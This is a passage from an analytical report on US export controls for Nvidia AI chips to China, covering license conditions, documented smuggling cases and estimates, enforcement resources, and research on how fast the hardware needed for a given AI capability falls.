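The CNAS argument is about what officials cannot see after export, but a visit to New Matrix's address before approval would have raised suspicion. BIS may have been short of staff or time. Its staff were also under pressure from Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS and had pushed them to speed up H200 approvals, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. In some cases he told them to approve exports over other departments' objections, according to a summary of that report in *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (Stanciuc, 2026).

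The government had also let its main screening tool fall out of date. AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reports that Representative Gregory Meeks complained in July that the Commerce Department had added no Chinese companies to an export control list since October, the longest gap in more than a decade. The department had reportedly held off listing more than 100 companies that officials had flagged as security risks, including the AI developer DeepSeek, to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. A seller can therefore truthfully certify that a customer is not on the Entity List even if Washington considered listing that customer and chose not to.

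### Few deliveries, and China's own limits

Very few of the approved chips reached Chinese data centers. Kessler told Congress in July that exports had been "minimal". By August ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s, according to Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). Beijing had set up its own case-by-case import licenses. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that each company must keep most of its American allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, outside the mainland.

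Washington offers case-by-case review only for chips to be used in China or Macau, while Beijing wants most of the chips to stay off the mainland. This mismatch may help explain why about 600,000 H200s had piled up by November in Hong Kong, which US export rules treat as part of China. *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (AsiaOne, 2026) cites two people for that figure. Small quantities had reached the mainland through intermediaries. An eight-chip H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan on the mainland, about three times its price a year earlier, so anyone with access to the stockpile has a strong reason to sell from it quietly. Nvidia announced its halt to licensed shipments later in November.

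Chinese companies also avoided the rule by buying chips weaker than the H200. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent reportedly ordered more than three million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards for over $35 billion. These cards comply with the export limits, so the January certifications do not cover them, regardless of who uses them.

Because so few H200s have been delivered, there is little evidence from 2026 about whether buyers keep their promises, but there is more about how carefully BIS examined those promises before approving the sales.

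### The case for selling and the case against

Supporters of the sales first cite the revenue, since Nvidia agreed to give the US government 25% of its H200 sales to China. But that share also gives the government a financial reason to approve more sales, and it brings in little if Beijing keeps the chips out.

They also argue that it is better for China to depend on American technology than to build its own. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, who lobbied for the H200 approval, argues that restrictions could help Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, build a protected market, as EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* reports. Beijing seems to take the risk of dependence seriously, but it has responded by limiting imports. Chinese officials reportedly told companies that they could buy H200s to train models, fewer than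 200,000 in total, and should favor Chinese processors for running them. If that division holds, the dependence argument is weaker, because Huawei gets its protected market anyway and American chips go to the work where Chinese ones are weakest.

Opponents think the chips are too useful to sell to China at all. Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* (2026) reports that Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, warned at a hearing that China would probably overtake the United States in AI if it could buy Nvidia's chips freely. Expert witnesses at the hearing doubted that China was about to take the lead, but they too feared that wider access would speed up its AI and military programs. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, also opposes selling China powerful chips. A week after the rule took effect, Mast's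 committee voted 42 to 2 for a bill that would let Congress block such exports, according to Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee* (2026). David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, objected that the bill would restrict the president in dealing with China.

The two sides disagree more about whether ordinary commercial use by Chinese companies is dangerous than about the license conditions. Mast would see a problem if Tencent trained a world-leading model on H200s, even if the company were entirely honest, and no certification about military users would address that. Nvidia takes nearly the opposite view. Its spokesman John Rizzo told the New York Times that it "makes no sense for the Chinese military to depend on American technology". If he is right, the military conditions are almost unnecessary.

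### Whether the conditions supply knowledge or assign blame

Under the conditions, BIS learns before export the names of intended remote users and how the buyer says it will screen them, and it can refuse the license if the answers look wrong. This is real end-user control, but its effectiveness depends on how thoroughly officials check the answers.

After delivery, the conditions mostly help establish who is at fault. In the Hangzhou case, Nvidia can show that it asked the right questions and passed on the answers, so it is hard to accuse Nvidia of having known about the contractor. The cloud company made a false statement on the record. BIS could put the company on the Entity List and refuse its future orders, but would have no practical way to recover the 5,000 chips.

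Fear of blame can still deter a firm from breaking the license conditions if it expects to be found out and has something to lose. Tencent, which has approval for 150,000 chips and good reason to want more, would take a serious risk by serving one military customer. A front company risks almost nothing, because its owners can register another one. License conditions therefore work best on large, established firms, but these firms also have the most ambitious AI programs, and opponents of the sales least want to supply them.

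## Chips that reached China after legal export

Front companies were moving AI chips to China well before BIS attached conditions to its licenses. In one case that came to light in 2024, a company in eastern China ordered about 2,400 Nvidia H100s for $120 million. A broker in Malaysia helped it set up a shell company there (a firm with little business of its own, used to hide another) and rented space in a Malaysian data center to house the chips. According to reporting quoted in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the order was large enough to trigger a mandatory visit by Nvidia staff. The chips went on to China some weeks after they arrived in Malaysia.

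*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) takes the case from an investigation by The Information, whose reporters interviewed eight smugglers, several Nvidia employees and some authorized distributors. No court has tested the story, and it depends partly on the word of the smugglers. If it is accurate, the chips disappeared after passing an inspection meant to catch diversion. An inspection shows only where a chip is on the day of the visit, and that day the chips were at the location listed in the paperwork. Nothing in the account suggests that the US government noticed the diversion, and without a date for the shipment it is impossible to say how long it went undetected.

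### Two American prosecutions

The largest prosecution so far concerns Super Micro Computer, a California company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. According to the US Department of Justice's March 2026 press release *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, a co-founder of the company, a manager in its Taiwan office and an outside broker got a Southeast Asian firm to order servers in its own name. The servers went to Taiwan, then to the firm, and from there to China in disguised packaging. False records named the firm as the end user.

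The firm bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Newspapers often repeat this purchase figure as the amount smuggled. The only amount the department explicitly says went to China is at least $510 million worth, over a few weeks from late April 2025. However, Epoch AI quotes a passage of the indictment alleging that most of the servers ended up there.

Super Micro's compliance staff audited the buyer's stock in August 2025, and the Commerce Department later inspected it. Prosecutors allege that the real servers had already gone, and that the defendants prepared for these visits by filling warehouses with thousands of non-working replicas. The authorities therefore lost track of the servers between their delivery in Southeast Asia and the first visit, a gap of at least three months for some of them. The press release was published more than a year after some of the buyer's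 purchases and about ten months after the $510 million in shipments. It does not describe what first made investigators suspicious.

These are mostly still allegations. The broker pleaded guilty in October 2026, the co-founder has pleaded not guilty and is awaiting trial, and the manager is a fugitive (The Straits Times, *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with S’pore-based Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology*, 2026). Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro, which blames "three rogue individuals" for getting around its compliance process.

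*What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) cites reporting that identifies the buyer as a Bangkok firm called OBON. The servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data-center capacity, and all of Thailand has only a few hundred, so an obscure company was unlikely to be running them. Asking about electricity might have exposed the scheme earlier, without tracing any serial numbers. But BIS did not require licenses for Thailand as a destination until November 2026, so officials had no license application through which to ask about an ordinary sale there.

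In December 2025 the US Department of Justice described a second case, in which a network bought chips supposedly for customers in the United States or in countries where exports needed no license. A sale within the United States involves no export, so BIS has nothing to review. When the chips left the country, the shipping papers allegedly listed them as generic computer parts. The Wire China reports that a businessman bought thousands of Nvidia chips from Lenovo through a shell company in Houston, starting in October 2024, in a scheme that ran for eight months. Based on his plea deal, Epoch AI estimates that 1,776 H100s reached China.

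Strictly speaking, this was not a legal export. Officials lost track of the chips at the domestic sale, and the export record, normally the last information they get, was false. The department announced the case about fourteen months after the first purchases.

Some schemes have failed, at least in part. Fortune (2026) describes a Florida case in which prosecutors say 400 of Nvidia's older A100s reached China through Thailand and Malaysia, while law enforcement stopped two more shipments, one of ten supercomputers containing H100s and one of 50 H200s. In another case, a California exporter declared a customer in Singapore on an invoice for more than $28.4 million. Technology Magazine's *Arrests Made as Millions of Nvidia Chips Smuggled into China* reports that US export control officers found no such company at the address. The "millions" in the title refers to dollars; the case involved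 far fewer than a million chips. An address check is among the simplest end-user controls, but this one exposed the false declaration only after the goods had shipped.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a data-center company based in Singapore, is a harder case because much of its known business was probably legal. It bought Nvidia servers, installed them in Southeast Asia and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. US rules generally allowed this if neither the chips' owner nor its ultimate parent was headquartered in China. Grunewald points out that Megaspeed still looks rather like a Chinese company. Alibaba reportedly lent it money and took its Malaysian business as collateral, and people at its Singapore office told reporters that most of its directors lived in China.

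The US Department of Justice's *JOINT STATEMENT FROM DEPARTMENT OF COMMERCE AND DEPARTMENT OF JUSTICE* (2026) gives the official chronology. The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 after it detected suspicious activity while monitoring for chip diversion. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. BIS agents and Singaporean police visited Megaspeed that month and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead in the investigation.

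Tom's Hardware, summarizing the New York Times, reports that on an earlier visit to Megaspeed's Malaysian data center, in late 2024, BIS inspectors found servers still sealed in their crates. That is odd for a company that rents out working machines, but it proves nothing, since new equipment sometimes waits for power or cooling.

The number of missing chips is in dispute. Megaspeed reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth $4.6 billion or more, from 2023 through November 2025. When Nvidia audited the company in late 2025 at the US government's request, it initially found about 86,000 of them, leaving about 50,000 unaccounted for. Two of the eight data-center operators that Nvidia said it had visited told reporters that they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Nvidia later said that it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, but it has not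 published a count for those warehouses. The 50,000 chips may have gone to China, or they may have been in a warehouse in Malaysia. Megaspeed denies smuggling any.

Prosecutors made their most direct allegation on December 8, 2026, when the US Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) announced a new version of the Super Micro indictment. The new indictment adds a Chinese businessman and alleges that he and the other defendants diverted servers for Megaspeed and its customers, among others. He allegedly used his own companies to hide who the orders were for. According to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026), the Justice Department says that one of these companies develops components for Chinese missile and radar systems, and that some of Megaspeed's customers had ties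 to the Chinese military. The businessman is a fugitive, and prosecutors have not charged Megaspeed.

The Business Times' *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) reports that a GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 of Nvidia's most advanced chips, was in a Chinese data center linked to Megaspeed's former chief executive. Voltgrid News' *Gigabyte Calls Shanghai GB300 NVL72 Rack a Licensed 2025 Malaysia Sample* (2026) reports that Gigabyte, a Taiwanese manufacturer, responded that the rack was a licensed sample it had shipped to Malaysia in late 2025. If Gigabyte is right, the export to Malaysia was legal, but nobody has confirmed how the rack then got to Shanghai.

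The Megaspeed case counts partly against the CNAS argument because, by the government's account, officials noticed something wrong through their own monitoring within about a year of the company's founding. But they could not turn that suspicion into a reliable count of chips. About two years after the investigation began, public statements still conflict over whether 50,000 chips are missing. Accounts also differ on how hard the government tried. *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a New York Times report that the Commerce Department's inquiry stalled after Nvidia's lawyer intervened. The joint statement presents the same events as an ordinary handover to prosecutors. If the newspaper is right, some of the delay was unrelated to the difficulty of tracking chips.

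### Estimates of how many chips China obtained

Cases like these are a poor guide to the total because well-run schemes go undetected. The three best-known estimates of the total cover different periods and use different units.

| Estimate | Period | Central figure | Range | Method | Counts chips rented abroad? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand | Number of sellers times chips per seller, and similar calculations | No |
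| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million | Alleged diversions, combined with a model of the resale market in China | No |
| SemiAnalysis | Not stated; published November 2026 | More than 1.5 gigawatts | None published | A private model of where each AI chip is made and where it goes | Apparently not |

Grunewald and Fist started from press reports and 132 advertisements for banned chips or servers on Chinese websites. They estimated the number of sellers and how much each sold in a year, attached a probability to each guess, and combined the results. They acknowledge that some of the advertisements were probably fake and that large deals would never appear on a public website. They sometimes claim more than their model supports, writing in one passage that the evidence "strongly suggests" at least 100,000 smuggled chips, although their range begins at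 10,000.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimated the total in two ways and combined the results. First, it added up alleged diversion cases, discounted them for false or exaggerated claims, and scaled the result up to account for undiscovered cases. This gave a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents, a unit that counts a faster chip as more than one H100. It then estimated the volume that resale dealers in China handle, which gave about 700,000.

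The resale model takes several of its assumptions from Grunewald and Fist, so the agreement between the resale and diversion estimates is weaker evidence than it appears. The diversion estimate also relies heavily on two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, which account for 252,000 of the roughly 282,000 H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's list. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of Megaspeed's missing chips reached China, but it treats the two cases as separate. The December indictment alleges that some of the Super Micro servers were for Megaspeed and its customers, so the model may count some chips twice.

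The largest uncertainty is the share of smuggling that is detected. Epoch AI's median guess is about 25%, citing detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, but it considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible. The 282,000 known H100-equivalents would imply a total of about 350,000 if journalists and investigators had found 80% of the smuggled chips, and 2.8 million if they had found 10%, before any discount for false allegations.

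The gigawatt figure comes from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on the chip industry. *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026) first gave it in November. It covers restricted Nvidia chips that "ultimately ended up in China" and leaves out those that Nvidia designed to comply with the rules, such as the H20. The firm gives no range, and only subscribers can see its model, so outsiders cannot check it.

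*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, December 2026) supports the figure with public trade statistics. China reports importing 75 times more servers from Taiwan, by value, than Taiwan reports sending there. Much of the gap comes from how the two governments keep records. If a Taiwanese server goes to Malaysia and then to China, Taiwan records an export to Malaysia, while China records an import of Taiwanese origin. The gap therefore reveals trade through third countries, but ordinary servers can legally take the same route. *No Red Flags* argues that many of these servers must contain AI chips, because the average price of those coming through Malaysia and Indonesia is $350,000 to $450,000. That inference is reasonable for AI chips in general, but an average price does not show that the chips were banned ones, or how many there were.

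SemiAnalysis's figure of 1.5 gigawatts has to be converted to chips before it can be compared with the others. Epoch AI estimates that the Super Micro servers contained about 80,000 chips, and Grunewald says they needed a little over 100 megawatts. At that ratio, 1.5 gigawatts would power roughly 1.2 million chips, or somewhat fewer. Epoch AI's median estimate is 466,000 chips through 2025, with an upper bound of 1.1 million. SemiAnalysis's figure is higher, but it probably includes much of 2026, when SemiAnalysis believes the trade grew.

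Epoch AI's and CNAS's estimates for 2024 are closer than their headline numbers. For that year alone, Epoch AI estimates 169,000 chips, and the CNAS model estimates about 136,000. The two estimates are not independent, since Epoch AI's builds on the earlier one from CNAS, and Fist and Grunewald, who wrote the CNAS paper, commented on Epoch AI's before publication.

None of the three totals includes chips that Chinese companies legally rent in other countries. Grunewald adds smuggled and rented chips together and concludes that they probably make up almost half of the computing power available to China.

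Documented shipments are tiny by comparison. C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, searched Chinese government records and Asian trade data and found 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that were diverted through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips in about six months, and that most of these buyers had ties to the government and the defense industry. These purchases are among the few pieces of evidence about who uses smuggled chips, because most investigations can't trace chips past the Chinese border.

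### What BIS has to work with

BIS has few people to cover a large area. As of mid-2025 it had six export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia, according to Grunewald and Fist. One of them handled investigations, inspections and outreach for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia, the region most of the chips in these cases passed through. In May 2024 the bureau reportedly had two in-house Mandarin speakers. It has typically completed somewhat more than a thousand end-use checks a year worldwide, covering all controlled products. Chinese law and an agreement between the two governments limit what it can investigate inside China.

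BIS had a total budget of $191 million in 2025. In 2024 it had $55 million for export enforcement, to cover all controlled goods, including those bound for Russia. Grunewald and Fist estimate that AI chip smugglers can spend more than fifteen times as much as BIS can on stopping them. That ratio depends on their uncertain estimate of how many chips are smuggled, but a single order in the Malaysian case cost more than twice the 2024 enforcement budget.

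BIS has since hired more enforcement officers, and the White House asked Congress to give the bureau $313 million for fiscal year 2026. The Justice Department counts seventeen defendants in six semiconductor smuggling investigations under the current administration.

More inspectors would help most with crude schemes, such as the nonexistent customer in Singapore. They would help less with chips that are present during a visit and gone a month later, unless inspectors returned often. Even one full count takes a lot of work when a company holds tens of thousands of chips. Nvidia needed several visits to count Megaspeed's, even though it knew what it had sold.

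Sellers could do more of this work, but the law gives them mixed reasons to do so. An exporter commits a crime only if it breaks the rules willfully, so Grunewald and Fist argue that companies have an incentive to do the required checks and learn nothing more. Nvidia also sells mostly to server makers, which sell to distributors, which may sell to other distributors. Nvidia has responded that illicit trade "would be a burden on our business, not a benefit", and has recently stepped up its tracking of chips in Southeast Asia.

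### Shell companies and the affiliates rule

Adding a company to the Entity List is slow because someone has to identify it and gather evidence, several departments have to agree, and the government has to publish the decision. A person can register a new shell company online in hours or days, while Grunewald and Fist write that an investigator may need years to show what it is for. By the time the shell company is listed, its owners may have stopped using it. Private lists have the same weakness. Super Micro says it blocked Megaspeed in February 2025, but blocking one company doesn't stop others from ordering on its behalf, as prosecutors allege happened with Megaspeed.

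BIS tried to close part of this gap in September 2025 with the affiliates rule. Until then, a listing did not automatically cover a company's legally separate subsidiaries, so a listed firm could set up a new subsidiary and buy through it. The rule extended the restrictions to any company in which listed firms together own 50% or more, directly or through other companies. If two listed firms each own 30% of a third company, the rule covers that company even if officials don't know it exists. An exporter that knows a company has a listed owner must determine the size of the owner's stake or apply for a license.

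The rule shifted the work of finding subsidiaries from BIS to exporters and applied the restriction from the day a subsidiary was founded. For companies whose ownership is on record, this is an improvement over a list of names. The rule was in force for about six weeks before BIS suspended it, following a trade truce with Beijing, from November 10, 2025 through November 9, 2026. It takes effect again on November 10, 2026 unless BIS extends the suspension.

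Even in force, the affiliates rule would probably have made little difference in the cases above. The 2,400 H100s went to a shell company whose Chinese parent made electrical appliances, and nothing in the account suggests that the parent was on any list. The 2023 rules already required a license for chips like these if the buyer's parent had its headquarters in China. The shell company evaded that ownership test by hiding its parent, and it could have evaded another one the same way. The Bangkok firm was allegedly a willing intermediary, and such a firm need not have a listed owner. The affiliates rule is better suited to companies like New Matrix, whose main owners have links on paper to a listed investment firm, but even there it would apply only if listed firms held at least half of the shares.

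Cases like these help explain why BIS extended its license requirement to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and two other countries in November 2026. Honest data-center companies there now need a license for chips they could previously buy without one, largely because officials could not identify the dishonest ones in time.

### Are large clusters too big to hide?

Skeptics reply that nobody can hide a large cluster of chips for long, because it needs a big building, a lot of electricity and constant maintenance. In December 2025, Nvidia dismissed as "far-fetched" an unverified report that smugglers had set up phantom data centers abroad, then taken them apart to supply chips to the Chinese developer DeepSeek (Alleyne 2025, *Nvidia Calls DeepSeek Smuggling Claims ‘Far-Fetched’*). Three months later, federal prosecutors alleged that smugglers had shown inspectors thousands of fake servers. This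 allegation makes an elaborate deception harder to rule out, though it does not confirm the report about DeepSeek.

Large clusters are conspicuous, as skeptics say, but the owner of one in China has little reason to hide it, since selling export-controlled chips is not illegal there. American inspectors cannot easily visit, and satellite images can show the building and its power lines but not whether the racks hold Nvidia's chips or Huawei's. Size is more useful for checking the country that the chips supposedly went to. If a company in Thailand has bought 100 megawatts' worth of servers, there should be a very large data center in Thailand, and an official could discover its absence without leaving Washington.

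Most exported chips stay where they were sent. Epoch AI's median estimate of diverted chips amounts to about 3% of the world's AI computing power. Even on the worst reading of the Megaspeed audit, nearly two-thirds of the company's chips were in the data centers where they were supposed to be. A blanket license requirement therefore mostly affects buyers who have done nothing wrong.

But the same 3% is about a third of all the computing power in China, so smuggling may have increased what the country had from legal imports and its own factories by about half. That is a serious setback if the United States wants to keep its lead, though it and its allies still have far more chips. Much less smuggling would be enough to defeat a policy of denying China any model above a given size. At the chip speed assumed earlier, the single order of 2,400 chips in the Malaysian case could finish a training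 run at the EU's threshold in about four months.

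## How much hardware a given AI capability needs, and how fast that falls

As training methods improve, the same number of smuggled chips can train more capable models. Fist, Burga and Chilukuri rely on a projection of the pace of that improvement by Paul Scharre, the director of studies at CNAS. Later measurements support the direction of his projection but vary widely on the speed.

### Scharre's projection

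*Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (Scharre, 2024) starts from GPT-4, a leading OpenAI model that finished training in 2022, and uses estimates that its final training run took 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations and cost $50 million. It assumes that two trends will continue. Algorithmic efficiency doubles every 8.4 months, so developers need about 2.7 times fewer operations each year to reach the same performance. The computing power that a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years, so each operation becomes about 1.4 times cheaper each year. Together, these trends would cut the cost of matching a given model by a factor of about 3.7 a year.

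At that rate, matching GPT-4 would cost $4 million in 2024 and $250,000 in 2026. Scharre rounds up generously to a thousandfold fall in five years, as his two rates give about 740-fold. Algorithms contribute a factor of 140 and cheaper chips a factor of only about five. The slow ends of his ranges for both trends give a five-year fall of about 80-fold, and the fast ends give more than 20,000-fold.

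Scharre then considered a developer that export controls cut off from every chip newer than Nvidia's 2020 A100, but that can buy as many old chips as it can pay for. Because newer chips do more per dollar, this developer pays about twice as much as its unrestricted rivals for a training run in 2022, nearly four times as much in 2024 and ten times as much in 2027. It soon cannot afford to keep up with the leaders. But if better algorithms are public, it can wait until they make up for its worse chips. If algorithmic efficiency doubles every 8.4 months, this takes about 28 months for a tenfold disadvantage, which fits Scharre's forecast that restricted developers would trail by two to three years. On his assumptions, the delay grows by about four months a year because the chip gap keeps widening.

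Some of Scharre's dollar figures for the restricted developer are too low. He writes that matching a leading 2026 model would at first cost the developer more than $10 billion, and that algorithmic progress alone would cut this to about $50 million by 2030. His rates of progress produce that 200-fold fall in four years only if the developer also gets the better chips that the controls are supposed to deny it. Algorithms alone would cut the cost about 50-fold, to roughly $200 million. This mistake does not affect the forecast of a two-to-three-year delay.

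Scharre called these figures projections of current trends, not predictions. He ignored the engineering difficulty of making huge numbers of old chips work together. He also warned that the fall in cost could slow if leading companies stopped publishing their methods, or if algorithmic progress depended on the rapid growth in computing power. Later research has given considerable support to the last warning.

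### From operations to chips

Scharre counts dollars, but export controls restrict chips, and a wealthy government may find it easier to pay ten times as much than to obtain ten times as many chips. The earlier formula for the number of chips used the speed that a chip sustains. With the peak speed from the data sheet, it becomes

chips needed = training operations ÷ (operations per second per chip × utilization × seconds)

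Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that it achieves in practice.

Suppose that a model takes 2 × 10²⁵ operations, about as many as GPT-4. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second at its peak. With 40% utilization and 90 days (7,776,000 seconds), the developer needs

2 × 10²⁵ ÷ (10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,776,000) ≈ 6,400 chips.

If better algorithms cut the number of operations to a third each year, the developer needs only 1/27 as many after three years, and about 240 H100s are enough. If it can also buy chips that are 2.5 times faster, it needs only about 95. The factor of 2.5 is based on Rahman (2024), who found that AI chips had been doubling in speed about every 2.3 years. Both rates are assumptions about the future.

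Utilization and training time matter less than algorithmic progress. Halving utilization from 40% to 20% doubles the number of chips a developer needs, and extending training from 90 to 180 days halves it. Each of these is a one-time change, whereas algorithmic gains compound every year.

A fall from 6,400 chips to 240 would make diversion much harder to notice. The Malaysian order of 2,400 chips was big enough to trigger an inspection, while 240 H100s fit into 30 ordinary servers. A developer might not even have to smuggle chips, because about 1,600 H20s could do the same work. That is well under the Institute for Progress's estimate of how many H20s a Chinese site could hold before it counted as a supercomputer.

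### How fast chips improve

Chips have improved somewhat faster than Scharre assumed. Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49% more performance each year since 2023, or a doubling every 1.7 years. Scharre's rate amounts to 39% a year, within Epoch AI's range of 36% to 66%. Performance per dollar hardly changed until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation.

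Scharre had projected a fivefold penalty for 2025, which can be roughly checked against the same data. In the third quarter of 2025, a dollar spent on the H20 bought about a third as much processing performance as a dollar spent on the H100, and about a seventh as much as one spent on the GB300, a Blackwell chip. His projection was therefore close for a developer that bought only legal American chips, but many Chinese developers could also rent chips abroad or buy smuggled ones. The comparison also leaves out memory bandwidth, where the H20 is strong, so it is a better guide to training than to running a finished model.

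### What published models can show

Algorithmic progress is harder to measure because no data sheet reports it. Scharre's figure came from an early version of a study by Anson Ho and colleagues, who compared hundreds of published language models. They fitted a statistical model that related each language model's performance to its size, amount of training data and release date. If a newer model did better than an older one of the same size trained on the same amount of data, they attributed the difference to better algorithms. Their central estimate was that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance falls about threefold a year.

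Later studies mostly found faster progress. Ho reviewed them in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, and their central estimates run from 3 to 20 times a year. His own best guess is tenfold a year, but he thinks anything from twofold to fiftyfold is plausible. In one simple comparison he cites, gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model from 2025, took about as much computation to train as GPT-3 did in 2020 but did much better on a broad test of knowledge. He calculates that this implies progress of two to five times a year.

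Comparing published models captures everything developers did, including tricks that nobody has studied separately, and covers models big enough to matter. But the data are poor, because companies often keep their training computation secret, so researchers have to estimate it, and few models reach exactly the same level of performance. Comparing just two models can mislead. GPT-5 came out about a month after its competitor Grok 4, performed similarly and took about a fifth of the computation. If computation needs kept falling at that rate, they would fall more than 200-million-fold in a year.

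The statistics can also mislead. Ho's original method assumed that all companies had equally good algorithms and data at any one time, which he now calls clearly false. The economist Parker Whitfill argued that correcting this might lower the estimated growth rate by as much as a factor of nine. Leading developers also used more computation each year as their algorithms improved, so it is hard to tell from their models alone how much the algorithms would have helped without the extra computation.

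### What ablation experiments add

In an ablation experiment, researchers remove or replace one part of a training method, keep the rest the same, and measure how much more computation they need for the same result. This identifies causes, which comparing published models can't do. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested many of the best-known improvements this way. Most saved less than half the computation. Combining all the improvements tested in small models reduced the computation needed by a factor of 7.9 compared with an older design. Multiplying the separate savings would have predicted a factor of 21.7, so some of the improvements overlap.

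The researchers then looked for gains that grow with the size of the training run, and found that the switch from LSTMs to Transformers produced a large one. An LSTM is an older type of neural network that reads text one piece at a time, and nearly all current language models use the Transformer design. The Transformer needed about 8 times less computation than the LSTM to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a better level. The researchers extrapolated to the large training runs of 2023 and estimated a reduction of about 350-fold. Developers made another gain of this kind when they learned to balance model size against the amount of training data. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88% of the progress that the researchers could explain between 2012 and 2023. All the changes together amount to a gain of about 2.1-fold a year.

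Leading developers' rate of progress can differ from the rate at which the computation needed for a fixed capability falls. Suppose someone invents a design that saves more computation the larger the training run. Leading developers run larger training runs each year, so their measured saving over the old design keeps rising even if nobody invents anything else. A developer that only wants to match a particular older model gets the saving once. In an example from Gundlach and colleagues, the same series of models improves by 63% a year when compared with LSTMs and not at all when compared with ordinary Transformers. Export control projections that carry the leaders' rate forward can therefore exaggerate how fast the hardware needed for a given capability will fall.

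*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) also separated the two kinds of progress. Improvements that work at any scale cut the computation needed by up to 3.5-fold, while the most valuable ones needed a lot of computation. The paper concludes that export controls may slow AI progress but cannot fully prevent it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) presents a simplified model, rather than an estimate, of an extreme case in which better algorithms help only developers with enough computing power to use them. In that case, controls that kept a rival's training runs small would also keep the rival from benefiting from new algorithms.

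Alibaba and Tencent already work at a large enough scale to get the full benefit of Transformers. Gundlach and colleagues worked at a vastly smaller scale. Their largest models had 29 million weights, and their experiments used at most about 10¹⁸ operations, which a single H100 could perform in under an hour at the speed assumed above. The need for scale is a greater obstacle for hobbyists and small criminal groups. It would hold back a large Chinese company only if some future method needed training runs beyond the company's reach to pay off.

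The small size of the experiments is also their main weakness. Epoch AI points out that the estimate for large training runs extrapolates across about five orders of magnitude, and that the researchers did not test better data or the further training a model gets after learning from general text. Better data may be the largest source of progress. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models with public methods and text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data cut the computation needed by a factor of 12, and better methods cut it by a factor of 3.7. Updating both together from 2019 to 2025 cut it by only a factor of 1.57 a year. They caution that their runs, of at most 10¹⁹ operations, were probably too small to show many of the gains that large developers get, and that careful data selection may matter less for large models.

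If AI progress comes mostly from data, the amount of hardware needed for a dangerous capability might not fall as fast as the amount needed for good test scores. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that newer models do well on benchmarks partly because developers train them on large amounts of artificially generated mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. He suspects that Llama 2, an older model trained mostly on ordinary web pages, still contains more information about obscure internet forum posts from 2008 than a newer model that easily beats it on tests. A developer that wants a model to help design a weapon has to find or produce data on weapon design. The hardware needed for that capability will fall more slowly than the hardware needed for benchmark scores if such data are scarce, but it could fall faster if a government laboratory already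 has them.

### How the rate changes the result

The table applies these estimates to the model that first needed 6,400 H100s. The last column shows how long better algorithms and data would take to make up for a tenfold hardware disadvantage.

| Assumed yearly saving | Based on | H100s needed after three years | Chips needed if they are also 2.5 times faster | Years to make up for a tenfold hardware disadvantage |
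|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.57-fold | Patel and Han | 1,660 | 660 | 5.1 |
| 2.1-fold | Gundlach and colleagues | 690 | 280 | 3.1 |
| 2.7-fold | Scharre | 330 | 130 | 2.3 |
| 3-fold | Worked example | 240 | 95 | 2.1 |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI, best guess | 6 | 3 | 1.0 |

The rows do not measure quite the same thing, because the tenfold guess includes training after the general-text stage and the two lowest figures leave it out. None of the studies measured a dangerous capability. The chip counts in the bottom row are also unrealistic, because so few chips might not have enough memory to train the model.

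Even at the slowest rate, the number of H100s needed falls by about three-quarters in three years. The third premise of the CNAS argument, that a given capability needs less and less hardware, therefore looks sound. Scharre's figure of two to three years is in the middle of the range, but a one-year delay and a five-year delay would have very different value to a government.

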